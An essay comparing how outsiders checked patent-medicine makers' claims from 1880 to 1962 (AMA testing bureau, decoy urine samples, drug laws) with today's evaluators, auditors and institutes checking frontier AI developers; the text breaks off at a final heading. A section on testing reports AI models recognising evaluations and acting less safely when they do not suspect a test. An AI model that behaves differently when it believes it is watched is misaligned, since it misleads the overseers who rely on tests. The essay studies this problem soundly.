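# Who can check AI developers' claims? Independent verifiers from the patent-medicine era to frontier AI

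## The patent-medicine trade and the claims of AI developers

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish claims about what those models can do and how much harm they could cause, but keep most of the evidence to themselves. Americans who bought medicine around 1900 were in a similar position, relying on advertisements while the seller knew what was in the bottle. A verifier is any body outside the seller that checks the seller's claims and reports the result. Several kinds developed around the medicine trade between about 1880 and 1962. Physicians set up a testing bureau, magazines published exposés, and state and federal chemists analysed medicines sold in shops. By the end of the period, a federal agency could keep a drug off the market until its maker had proved that it worked. The verifiers of AI developers are much newer, and few can compel a developer to do anything.

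### What was in the bottle

A patent medicine was a packaged medicine sold to the public under a brand name, usually with a secret formula. People also called it a nostrum or a proprietary medicine. "Proprietary" is the more accurate word, because hardly any of these products had a patent. Duke University Libraries' exhibit *Palatable Poisons* traces the older name to the "letters patent" of the English crown. In *The Great American Fraud*, which reprints his series for the magazine *Collier's Weekly*, the reporter Samuel Hopkins Adams (1905) complained that the United States Patent Office registered trade marks without inquiring into the products behind them. This suited the sellers, because a patent would have made the formula public. A trade mark protected only the name, so a maker could change the recipe when opium grew expensive and keep selling under the same label.

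The makers were mostly businessmen, often without medical training, and many of their customers bought from them because they couldn't afford a physician. The medicines varied considerably, but often they were alcoholic drinks. An official state analysis found 44 per cent alcohol in Hostetter's Bitters, and Adams gave figures of 26 per cent for Ayer's Sarsaparilla and 20 per cent for Lydia Pinkham's compound for women. Peruna, the most prominent brand of 1905, contained seven drugs that together made up less than half of one per cent of the liquid. The rest was roughly three parts water to one part alcohol. A former agent for the company said a bottle cost the company between fifteen and eighteen cents, and it sold for a dollar. In August 1905 the federal Office of Indian Affairs forbade its licensed traders to sell Peruna, saying that people were buying it to get drunk.

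Other products contained stronger drugs. Catarrh powders contained cocaine, soothing syrups for infants contained opium, and headache powders contained acetanilid, a painkiller that could stop the heart. The Food and Drug Administration's chronology, *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, records that Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which contained morphine not mentioned on the label, killed many infants. One advertised cure for the morphine habit, which did satisfy the craving, contained about half a grain of a morphine salt per ounce, according to *Secret Remedies and Branded Products—IV* (1908), an article in the British journal *The Hospital*.

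Some products contained almost no medicine. Liquozone was nearly 99 per cent water, with a little sulphuric and sulphurous acid. Its promoter had advertised it as liquid oxygen, which would have frozen a customer's throat, and recommended it for diseases ranging from cancer to dandruff. *Secret Remedies and Branded Products—IV* described a catarrh remedy that came as two powders, one white and one pink. A chemist found only washing soda in both. Druggists paid eight dollars for a dozen boxes, although washing soda was worth only two or three cents a pound.

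Adams was making a case against the trade, so his adjectives should be read with caution, but his account of Peruna's contents came from its own proprietors. The owner, S. B. Hartman, repeatedly told Adams that no drug cures disease, with the possible exception of quinine for malaria. Hartman attributed any benefit from Peruna to the patient's belief, helped by the printed testimonials and a "gentle stimulation". Yet his book for customers, *The Ills of Life*, classed pneumonia, consumption and appendicitis as forms of catarrh, the complaint that Peruna was supposed to cure.

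### The size of the trade

*Collier's* published two conflicting estimates of the trade's size in 1905. The 1900 census had valued a year's output at $59,611,355. An article of 4 November 1905, in the same volume as Adams's own pieces, added five years of growth to that figure and estimated the trade at no less than $75 million wholesale, or about $100 million retail. The opening article, four weeks earlier, had given $75 million as what the public would spend. The wholesale figure is better because it at least starts from the census, though the growth added to it is a guess.

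A second estimate gives some support to the $75 million figure. Before the federal law of 1906 took effect, somebody calculated that more than 30,000 proprietary medicines were on the American market and sold 120 million packages a year, more than one for every person in the country. *Secret Remedies and Branded Products—IV* repeated these figures without naming their source, and they include products that physicians prescribed. Still, $75 million divided by 120 million packages is about 63 cents each at wholesale, close to the 67 cents the druggist paid for the box of washing soda.

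The *Druggists' Directory* for 1895 listed roughly 1,500 patent-medicine makers, most of them small. According to Adams, patent medicines brought in about two-thirds of the average small drugstore's business. One cut-rate store in Chicago, the Economical Drug Company, called patent medicines worthless on a window sign and had its salesmen tell customers they were wasting their money. Customers kept buying them even though the warning came from a seller who stood to lose the sale, and patent medicines remained a third of the store's trade.

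### Ethical drugs

Physicians nominally had a separate supply of medicines, then called ethical drugs, which makers advertised only to physicians. Some medical editors wanted a stricter definition. In June 1904 representatives of the state medical journals proposed to accept advertisements only for products whose makers published every ingredient and its amount and did not advertise in newspapers. *Proprietaries* (1904), an editorial from *Albright's Office Practitioner*, reported the plan and predicted that it would never come into force. It shrewdly observed that medical journals lived largely on advertising, and argued that published formulas would help druggists pass off cheap imitations. That argument was the standard defence of secrecy, and it has some merit, since an honest maker also loses when a rival copies the product.

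In practice, the line between ethical drugs and patent medicines was blurred. The makers of Syrup of Figs advertised it to newspaper readers as an extract of figs and to physicians as a preparation of senna, which is what it was. Adams also described an article, signed by a physician, that announced a startling new drug. A reputable medical journal rejected it after learning that the drug was proprietary, then rejected it again when it came back with an offer to pay advertising rates. More than twenty other medical publications later ran it as an ordinary article. So a physician might know little more about an ethical drug he prescribed than buyers knew about a patent medicine such as Peruna.

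### An outline of events, 1881 to 1962

- 1881: Makers of patent medicines form the Proprietary Association, their trade body, by the date in a history that CRN, a trade association for supplement makers, carries.
- March 1905: The American Medical Association announces its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which, as Simmons (1905), in *Letter from Chicago*, explained, will judge ethical drugs and list the acceptable ones in a book for physicians.
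- October 1905: *Collier's* begins its series on patent medicines.
- June 1906: Congress passes the Food and Drugs Act, which bars misbranded and adulterated foods and drugs from interstate commerce.
- 1938: After a poisonous solvent in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide kills 107 people, Congress requires makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it.
- 1962: After thalidomide, a sleeping pill, causes birth defects in thousands of children in western Europe, Congress requires makers to prove that a drug is effective as well.

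The three laws differ most in who had to prove what. Under the 1906 Act, a maker submitted nothing before going to market, and the government had to show that a label was false and misleading before it could remove the product (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). The 1938 law required makers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but an application was approved automatically if the agency did not act within a set time. Only the 1962 amendments required the agency's explicit approval. This is full approval regulation, under which nobody may sell a product until a government body has judged the evidence for it. It came 81 years after the sellers had organised. For most of that time a maker needed nobody's permission to sell a drug, so any checking had to happen by other means.

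### What AI developers claim, and who checks

Here, a developer is a company that trains and offers AI models. The models that matter most for public safety are frontier models, general-purpose systems that perform at or near the best level of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best models.

AI developers make two sorts of claim about their models. A capability claim is about what a model can do, such as solve a certain share of the problems in a published test or finish a programming job that would take an engineer a day. A safety claim is about the harm a model could cause or the safeguards against it. A developer may state that its model refuses to help with a cyberattack, or that the chance of the model doing serious damage of its own accord is low. Headline scores usually appear in a launch post, the announcement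 on the company's website. The developer describes the tests and safeguards in more detail in the system card, a document published with the model. Some developers also issue risk reports, in which they argue that the remaining danger is acceptable.

These documents contain far more information than a medicine label did in 1905, but the developer writes them and normally picks the tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives a test's precise conditions or lets readers judge whether the result would hold elsewhere. Readers also cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad finding.

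Several kinds of outsiders try to fill the gap in 2026. Some evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, have inside access to what the public cannot reach, such as unreleased models, internal records or staff. Independent testers, such as Epoch AI, run their own evaluations (structured tests) on models that anyone can use. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, examine models for dangers to the public. Journalists and academic researchers work from public products, documents and people willing to talk. Regulators and state attorneys general can act against a developer whose statements are false or missing, where the law allows. Certifiers and insurers have also taken an interest. Staff of the product-testing firm UL Solutions and of the AI Underwriting Company are among the many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

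In that paper, Brundage and colleagues mainly argue for audits, which are checks of a company's claims and practices that draw on non-public information. The lead author works at AVERI, an organisation that exists to promote such audits. The paper found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers give assessors non-public access, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it, and how much is published.

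### The comparison with early drug regulation

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in frontier development, has drawn the parallel most directly. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, she wrote that frontier AI is in its "Clark Stanley era". Stanley sold snake oil at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, reportedly after cutting open a live rattlesnake in front of the crowd. In 1916 federal chemists tested his liniment and found mainly mineral oil, and he paid a $20 fine. Javorsky wants an agency that could audit developers and would put the burden of proof on them, as drug laws eventually did with medicine makers.

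The Stanley story perhaps supports this argument more strongly than Javorsky suggests. The government already had its law and its laboratory, yet it took ten years from the passage of the Act to fine a famous fraud a trivial sum. Snake oil is a partly misleading comparison for AI, though, because most patent medicines did not do what their sellers promised, whereas frontier models do much of what developers say they do. An outside checker of AI therefore has the harder job of finding where a largely working product falls short of its description or does something the description leaves out. Javorsky also concedes that approval has drawbacks. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold, and she names regulators' growing aversion to risk as one of the main causes.

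Brundage and colleagues compare AI with a wider range of fields, including consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, and judge that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these. They propose a profession of private auditors so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for expertise. Several of the contributors work for organisations that could expect to do the auditing, though this doesn't refute the proposal. In the history of medicine regulation, Javorsky would go almost straight to the drug law of 1962, while *Frontier AI Auditing* describes something closer to the physicians' council of 1905, with better access and a body to oversee the auditors.

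Both proposals assume that people would believe the new checkers, but people did not automatically believe the old ones. Sellers of medicine could produce chemists' certificates, physicians' letters and endorsements from members of Congress, so a buyer in 1905 could find plenty of people to vouch for a medicine. Which checkers did people come to believe, and what did those checkers do to earn that trust?

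## Why buyers could not check the claims, and which AI claims anyone can check

Buyers need an outside checker only for claims they cannot check themselves. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap 2006) quotes an 1885 speech in which a member of Congress used shoes and food to explain which claims those were. A buyer might spot a paper-soled shoe by looking at it, he said. If not, he would discover the fraud when he wore the shoe, and he could then find some way to penalize the seller. Detecting adulterated food required scientific inspection, which was unavailable to ordinary consumers. The speaker wanted the government to intervene in food and leave shoes to the market.

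Economists later named these cases. Buyers can judge the quality of a search good before they pay, but they can judge an experience good only by using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

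These categories fit claims better than products, since a single bottle could carry all three kinds of claim. A customer could read the price of Peruna in the shop and find out at home whether it made him drunk. The claim that it would cure his catarrh was a credence claim, which a buyer cannot check even after using the product. If he recovered, he might have done so without it, and if he stayed ill, he might simply not have taken enough.

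Food companies such as Heinz built brand reputations to reassure their customers, but this did not solve the problem. Law and Libecap point out that concern for reputation restrains a seller only where buyers eventually learn about bad quality. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with a simpler safeguard, asking the mechanic for the part he replaced. The old part shows that he replaced something, but not that it needed replacing. In the paper's model, sellers deal honestly only if, among other conditions, customers can verify what the seller did or the law makes the seller liable for inadequate work. Buyers of patent medicines had neither protection, because the formula was secret and lawsuits did little against a manufacturer in another state.

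### Why failed medicines kept selling

The patent-medicine trade grew for more than a century, although disappointed customers might have been expected to give up after several bottles. Troesken (2010), in *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures*, calculated that the average American spent $0.39 on patent medicines in 1810, $12.69 in 1889 and $44.89 in 1939, all in 2009 dollars. Spending per person rose by a factor of 114 while output per person rose by a factor of five. Total spending over the period came to $158 billion, and growth slowed only after 1900.

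Troesken explains this with a model of a patient who has a chronic disease and tries one medicine after another, unaware that none of them works. The patient's belief that the next one will cure him is

1 / (k + f^n)

Here k is the buyer's knowledge, which starts at 1 for complete ignorance. The variable f is the number of failures he has observed, his own and other people's, and n sets how strongly those failures count. Multiplying this belief by the value of a cure gives the most he would pay for a bottle.

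Suppose a cure is worth $500 to him and that k and n are both 1. Before he has seen any failures, he would pay the full $500. One failure cuts this to $250, a second to $167 and a third to $125. Each failure lowers his belief by less than the one before, and his belief never reaches zero. A bottle of sarsaparilla cost a dollar for most of the nineteenth century, whatever the brand. At that price he keeps buying through 499 failures. By then he puts the chance of a cure at one in 500, so a bottle is worth exactly a dollar to him.

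| How strongly failures count (n) | Most he would pay after 1 failure | After 10 | After 100 | Failures through which he still buys at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $250 | $120 | $45 | about 249,000 |
| 1 | $250 | $45 | $4.95 | 499 |
| 2 | $250 | $4.95 | $0.05 | 22 |

Knowledge helps buyers less than one might hope. With n at 1, a buyer whose k is 100 starts out willing to pay only $5, yet he still buys through 400 failures. He need not be a fool to do so, because Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula in statistics, puts the chance of success after f straight failures at 1/(f + 2), nearly the same as the model with n at 1. Albert Prescott, a chemist at the University of Michigan, made the same point in 1881 when he compared a sick man trying remedies to a desperate man buying lottery tickets.

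Under the same model, a useless product can outsell a useful one. Suppose one new patient falls ill in each of four periods and buys one bottle per period until cured. Sales stay at one bottle per period if the medicine works, but if it doesn't, the patients accumulate and sales rise from one bottle to two, three and four. Troesken thinks better public health added to this effect, because people who would once have died young of typhoid lived long enough to develop the chronic complaints that patent medicines claimed to cure.

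However, the formula is an assumption, and Troesken never measures n. He also considers an alternative in which belief falls in a straight line to zero after five failures, which would have made the trade collapse. His evidence for the formula is indirect. For example, the industry spent 62 to 73 per cent more on advertising than its size or its other costs would predict, as one would expect if sellers had to persuade buyers despite many failures.

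Much of that advertising consisted of testimonials, which Troesken treats as false successes. The model subtracts them from the denominator, so belief becomes 1/(k + f^n − e), where e is the number of false successes the buyer has seen. When n is 1, each testimonial the buyer accepts cancels one failure. A buyer who has seen 600 failures values the next bottle at 83 cents and does not buy it, but he would buy it if he also accepted 101 testimonials.

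The medicine could also seem to work, because patients could feel the effect of a laxative or stimulant and might mistake it for the start of a cure. A new brand name also helped sellers, since buyers didn't hold the old brand's failures against it. Sellers even traded letters from the sick. In 1906 a Boston medical journal described a broker who had seven million of them, sorted by complaint, which he sold or rented to other sellers for a few dollars a thousand. The letter writers had all tried at least one remedy already, but the broker did not mind because "they will keep on trying new remedies until they die."

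Honest physicians did badly in this market. A physician who told a patient that his cancer was incurable offered him less than the advertisements did, and the physician's warning against patent medicines was another claim the patient could not check. *Scribner's Monthly*, defending its medical advertisements in 1881, declared, "There is no such thing as medical authority." Troesken observes that patients had little reason to trust the physician over the advertiser unless some independent authority told them who knew more.

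### Whether the sellers knew better

This account assumes that sellers were deceiving their customers. Leeson (2022) argues in *A normal market* that sellers in England between about 1750 and 1830 mostly were not, because sellers, doctors and buyers shared the same false beliefs about medicine.

His evidence includes 720 newspaper advertisements and ingredient lists for 181 medicines, which British medical writers published at the time. Mercury was the main ingredient in 25 of the medicines and opium in 24, and every main ingredient also appeared in physicians' reference books. Medical professionals owned perhaps 30 per cent of the English brands. The advertisements were less extravagant than their reputation, as only 15 per cent promised an infallible cure. Testimonials appeared in 21 per cent, and most gave enough detail for a doubtful reader to trace the person. When Sarah Adams found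 a testimonial in her name for Dr. Lambert's Nervous Balsam, she disputed it in the *Leeds Mercury*, and Lambert had to explain himself in public.

Leeson also infers from the sellers' conduct that they believed in their products. They spent heavily on advertising, which would have been wasted if disappointed customers had stopped buying. They also worked to stop distributors from watering the medicine down, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought it was useless.

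This is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that disappointed customers leave. In Troesken's model many of them stay, which makes heavy advertising profitable whether or not the seller believes the advertisements. The policing of distributors is also weak evidence, because even a cynical seller needed enough laxative or alcohol in the bottle for the customer to feel something.

Evidence about what people knew would better distinguish between the two accounts. Sellers' private letters and recipe books might show whether they took their own medicines or knowingly substituted cheaper ingredients. Another test would compare physicians' households with their neighbours'. If physicians shared the public's beliefs, both groups should have bought patent medicines about equally often. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a modern Swiss study of this kind, which found that the average person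 was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to have one of seven major operations. Sales figures after an exposé would be less informative, because in Troesken's model a better-informed buyer may still think a dollar worth risking.

The available evidence from America around 1905 leans towards deception. Hartman told Adams that no drug cures disease, even though his company was selling Peruna as a cure. Troesken also shows that well-trained physicians in the late nineteenth century could recognise many quack remedies, because they knew, for instance, that no medicine then on sale cured tuberculosis.

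Still, Leeson points out that a few vivid cases do not show what most sellers believed. He cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of American doctors prescribed proprietary preparations, and notes that by the late 1860s doctors widely considered alcohol effective against fever. People who sold alcoholic drinks as remedies may therefore have believed they were selling medicine.

Leeson's data are weak evidence about America in 1905. The advertisements stop in 1822, decades before scientists learned that germs cause disease, and were aimed at fairly prosperous readers, since even a small bottle cost the average Englishman nearly two days' pay. Leeson says he has not studied the American market. He also describes how a market can pass from one condition to the other when experts learn more and buyers do not. This probably happened in America over the nineteenth century, though nobody has shown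 it with data as good as his.

The disagreement matters for anyone designing a verifier, because a chemist can expose a seller who knows more than his customers. But a panel of experts will approve mercury as a medicine if the experts are as mistaken about it as the seller.

### Which AI claims outsiders can check

AI claims differ in how much access a checker needs. Some can be checked through ordinary use, others require systematic tests of the public product, and the rest require inside access.

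| Claim | What a checker needs | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model can write a program for a given job | Ordinary use: run the program | Faults that appear only later |
| The model answers medical questions accurately | The public product and expert graders | Errors on questions the testers did not ask |
| The model gets 80 per cent on a published test | The public product and the test questions | Whether the answers were in its training data |
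| The model refuses to help with cyberattacks | The public product and many attempts | Wordings that nobody tried |
| The developer does not train on customers' conversations | Company records and staff | Records the company withholds |
| An unreleased model is safe for staff to use | The model, logs of its use and staff | Behaviour that differs outside the test |

Many capability claims belong in the top row, which gives AI users an advantage over buyers of patent medicines. A mathematician does not have to trust the developer when a separate program can check a proof line by line. But which row a claim belongs in depends on the user. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a patient who asks about a rash may be no more able to judge the answer than a buyer of Peruna was to judge the medicine.

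Ordinary use is also a poor way to detect rare failures. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 requests, someone who sends it twenty requests a day will wait 500 days, on average, to see one. A tester can send 30,000 requests in much less time. If none of them fails, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, provided the requests resemble what users send.

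Some credence claims in AI concern billing rather than remote dangers. Many companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, and customers cannot easily verify the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that providers have a significant financial incentive to overstate it, and that a growing number of them are small companies with less reputation to lose.

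Even auditors with inside access cannot yet rule out serious deception by the company, according to Brundage and colleagues, who reserve the highest of their four assurance levels for audits that could do so.

### How testing a model differs from testing a medicine

A chemist who wanted to test a patent medicine could send someone to a drugstore for a bottle. The maker would never know, and the contents would not change on the way to the laboratory. If the maker later changed the recipe, the chemist could compare the old bottle with a new one.

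Most AI testers can save a system's answers but not the system itself, because the model usually runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can change the model or the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. Open-weight models are an exception. Anyone can download one, and the downloaded copy does not change, so a tester can keep it as they could keep a bottle of medicine.

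Unreleased models have no real counterpart in the medicine trade. An unsold tonic could not poison customers, but a model can cause harm without ever being on sale, for example if a developer's own staff use it or somebody steals it. Outsiders cannot test such a model at all, because they cannot buy access to it.

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, a problem that no chemist faced. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability with authors in the British government, explains that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives examples from Anthropic's models. During a web-research test called BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it was taking BrowseComp. In one set of alignment tests,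 which look for behaviour the developer did not intend, Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9 per cent of transcripts.

How much this changes behaviour is uncertain. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks that ranged from a single exchange to step-by-step control of a simulated robot. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it suggested suspicion of a test in 19 per cent of the single exchanges and 6 per cent of the robot-control episodes. One open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion and 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since a blatantly dangerous task might both look like a test and prompt a refusal. In another episode, a model went ahead and poured a liquid even though it had reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test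 and that refusing might be the correct answer.

Experiments that directly alter models' reasoning have also produced conflicting results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Reading the reasoning may not be enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

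Access to a model's internals may help when the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do this. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. An outsider who can only send questions to a public product cannot make such adjustments. Checking a claim such as "the model does not deceive its users" may therefore require inside access, even though the claim looks testable from outside. The same paper notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

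AI's real successes can also lead users to trust claims they cannot check. Most brands of sarsaparilla contained potassium iodide, which helped some people with an underactive thyroid. Troesken argues that their grateful endorsements helped sellers promote the drink for kidney disease and epilepsy. AI users see far more successes than sarsaparilla drinkers did. A programmer whose model has written good code for a year has good evidence about its coding but almost none about whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. It would still be natural for the programmer to trust the developer's claims about both.

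Patent medicines mainly hurt the people who took them, including children whose parents bought the syrup. Some of the worst harms from AI would fall on those who never chose the product, such as a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help. In Troesken's terms, the buyer may never count those failures. A satisfied customer could have no reason to pay for a check, and the hospital, which has good reason to want one, can't press for it by refusing to buy because it isn't a customer.

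## The American Medical Association's testing bureau

Buyers of patent medicines needed someone who had a laboratory and nothing to sell them to check the products. From 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the national organisation of physicians, came close to meeting this need, but its members sold treatment, a fact its opponents emphasised.

The association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry judged drugs that makers sold to physicians, while a separate office, easily confused with it, judged those sold to the public. According to SNAC's *American Medical Association. Dept. of Investigation*, an archival record, the association organised this second office in 1913 as the Propaganda Department, then renamed it the Bureau of Investigation in 1925 and the Department of Investigation in 1958.

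Arthur Cramp ran the bureau until 1935. Oliver Field, a later director who never met Cramp, said in an interview for the FDA's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1982) that Cramp had been a schoolteacher in Milwaukee, where his child fell ill and died at about the turn of the century. Cramp became convinced that the man he had called to treat the child was a quack, so he gave up teaching and went to medical school. He joined the AMA's staff in about 1906 and was investigating quacks there well before the department formally existed.

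### The Council's rules

Fishbein's *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* explains that the Council's main task at first was to advise the association's journal on which proprietary medicines to advertise. The Council then needed a laboratory to check that the products contained what their makers said. Each year it listed the products it accepted in a book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, and the association refused advertisements for anything that failed.

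One of the Council's earliest reports, from June 1905, dealt with headache remedies and appears in *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines*, an AMA collection transcribed by Project Gutenberg. The Council's chemists bought sealed packages on the open market in several cities, and at least two chemists examined each product. Makers had described some of the products as chemical compounds, but all were simple mixtures whose main ingredient was acetanilid, a painkiller that could stop the heart. Antikamnia was 68 per cent acetanilid, Phenalgin 57 per cent and Orangeine 43 per cent. These were the lowest figures any of the analysts had obtained, which made it hard for makers to claim that the report exaggerated. Testing several packages also showed that some boxes of Phenalgin contained ammonium carbonate and others had none.

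The Council judged products against numbered rules. Makers had to disclose each product's ingredients and their amounts. Anasarcin, a dropsy remedy from Tennessee, broke Rules 1 and 2 because its makers named the ingredients but not the proportions. They also claimed to use the isolated active principles of elder and sourwood, which no chemist had isolated. The drug also broke Rule 6 because the claims for it were misleading, exaggerated or false. The company said Anasarcin was far superior to digitalis, a standard heart drug, but the effects it described were those of squill, an old drug from the same group. The company also wrote in its circular that the remedy could bring the pulse down to 20 or 30 beats a minute.

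The Council applied other requirements when it rejected Agar-Lac, a laxative, in 1914. It objected that the name did not reveal the main active drug, phenolphthalein, and that the way the company sold the product would lead laymen to dose themselves. It also called a ready-made combination of this kind "unscientific". The Council's verdicts thus combined judgements on questions a chemist could settle, such as what was in Agar-Lac, with professional opinion on matters such as whether physicians ought to use ready-made mixtures.

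### From a letter to a published finding

Cramp's bureau often began its work when someone wrote to ask whether to believe an advertisement. The staff could check their files first. By Field's time a clerk had indexed these by product, person and any legal action, so the staff could quickly use an old case to answer a new letter.

If its files didn't help, the bureau could buy the product. In 1915 a Kansas firm advertised electric belts in *Billboard*, an entertainment trade paper that had boasted of how carefully it screened its advertisements. The firm invited travelling medicine showmen to resell the belts. The American Medical Association's *Mechanical Nostrums and Quackery of the Drugless Type* (1923) reports that somebody sent fifteen cents for a sample and received strips of red and yellow cotton covering small pieces of copper and zinc, with blotting paper between them. The price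 on the box was $2.50, about 27 times what showmen paid at $1.10 a dozen. An accompanying "lecture on electricity" recommended the belt for rheumatism, kidney trouble, constipation, "lost vitality" and many other complaints.

Chemists analyzed secret medicines in the laboratory that the bureau shared with the Council. The staff then compared the results with the advertisement to see whether such a mixture could do what the seller promised. The bureau could check some claims just by writing a letter. The makers of the Brooks Rupture Appliance told customers that the Surgeon General of the Army had used it for years and that the War Department had found it satisfactory in every case. When asked, the Surgeon General replied that this was not true and that, in his opinion, the device had no merit as a cure. The company also signed its letters with the name of the device's inventor, C. E. Brooks,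 who had been dead for years.

The bureau also republished evidence that would have been harder for it to collect itself. The Cartilage Company of Rochester, New York, sold an apparatus of straps and pulleys that it said would make anyone under 50 between two and five inches taller. A federal inspector wrote to 700 buyers and got 186 replies, of which 171 reported no benefit. Only three of the 15 satisfied customers were over 25, and the others may still have been growing naturally. The company invited doubtful readers to write to its references, but it paid the references for each inquiry they answered. One woman, who received about 20 cents per inquiry, swore that she had given her testimonial before trying the apparatus. In Troesken's model, false successes of this kind keep people buying, and a buyer who wrote to the references to check would have been told of another one.

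Cramp wrote up the findings for the association's weekly journal. The bureau then reprinted them in cheap pamphlets grouped by subject, such as cancer cures or cosmetics, and later in the book *Nostrums and Quackery*. The first volume appeared in 1911, and a second volume of about 800 pages followed in 1921.

### The Van Bysterveld decoys

A. W. Van Bysterveld of Grand Rapids, Michigan, offered to diagnose people for free by mail from a bottle of their urine. He said he used a secret process handed down by old European families and examined 25,000 bottles a year, which would be about 80 every working day. He then prescribed his own medicines at $1.25 a week.

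An ordinary customer could not check such a diagnosis, and one with a sore back might well believe that his kidneys were weak. *Skeptical Inquirer* magazine's *Arthur J. Cramp* (2018) describes how the AMA tested the firm between March and November 1910. The AMA's chemists mixed tap water, ammonia, aniline dye and pepsin, a digestive enzyme. The association mailed one sample, and correspondents in Iowa and Michigan mailed identical ones. Later, two vials of sugar water were mailed from different addresses in Chicago. The Quack Doctor's *Antonius W. Van Bysterveld, Expert Inspector of Urine* quotes the first three replies in full.

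| What was in the vial | What the firm diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Water, ammonia, dye and pepsin | Too much acid in the blood, a weak back, a tired and nervous feeling |
| The same mixture | Poor circulation, a faulty liver, gas affecting the heart, a cold in the back and stomach |
| The same mixture | Loss of albumin, weak back and kidneys, catarrh of the stomach and bowels |
| 95 per cent water, 5 per cent glucose (two vials) | Liver disease or digestive catarrh, with no mention of sugar |

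The test checked both consistency and accuracy. Identical liquids should get identical diagnoses under any theory of medicine, so the first three replies counted against Van Bysterveld even if physicians could not understand his secret process. The sugar water tested accuracy, because healthy urine contains almost no glucose and a competent analyst would have suspected severe diabetes. Five vials is a small sample, but a firm that missed that much sugar twice in a row could hardly have been examining the samples.

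The test also depended on Van Bysterveld being unable to tell a decoy from a patient. Testers of AI models can no longer count on a test passing for ordinary use, since some models can tell the two apart.

Cramp concluded that the examination was "a farce" and the diagnosis "a fake", and accused newspapers that ran the advertisements of sharing the profits. He also mocked Van Bysterveld's curled moustache. Van Bysterveld ignored the write-up and went on treating patients. The bureau's lack of legal power may have mattered less in his case than it seems, since a 1903 fine for practising without a licence hadn't stopped him either.

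### How far the findings reached

According to Cramp's *The Work of the Bureau of Investigation*, laymen were sending the bureau thousands of letters a year by the early 1930s, though they had rarely written to it 25 years earlier. The bureau had sent more than two million pamphlets to physicians and the public. It also supplied posters for county fairs and slides for lectures, and some school textbooks told pupils to write to it.

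Two million pamphlets is a small number compared with the trade's sales. Over 25 years it averages about 80,000 a year, or one for every 1,500 packages, using an estimate of yearly sales from before the 1906 Act. By Troesken's figures, spending per person was also far higher in 1939 than in 1889. It might have risen faster without the bureau, but the bureau did not put the trade out of business.

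The bureau probably had more effect through people who could turn sellers away. Advertising managers at newspapers and magazines wrote to it every day to ask about medical advertisements, and the Better Business Bureaus, which campaigned for truthful advertising, worked closely with Cramp. A manager who refused an advertisement could keep it from thousands of readers, most of whom would never have written to Chicago for a pamphlet.

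Government officials relied on the bureau too. Cramp wrote that if a man in Chicago asked the city's health department about a remedy, the department would say it could not answer and refer his letter to the AMA. State boards of health and federal offices did the same. Cramp thought this work belonged to the state, but that politics made it "well-nigh impossible for health agencies to tell unpleasant truths" when those truths threatened large commercial interests. A private association could tell them if it was willing to face libel suits. The 1906 Act also left a gap, since it covered what sellers printed on the package but not what they put in newspapers.

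Cramp overstated the contrast between timid officials and a frank profession, because much of his material came from government. He drew on post-office fraud orders, such as the one against the Cartilage Company, and on findings from the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. Harvey Wiley, the government's chief food and drug chemist, was one of the five men who signed the Council's 1905 report on headache remedies. Officials could evidently be blunt when they had a legal case to bring or a private body to publish for them, but they found it harder to tell an ordinary citizen that a product on sale in the local drugstore was worthless.

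### Were physicians suppressing their competitors?

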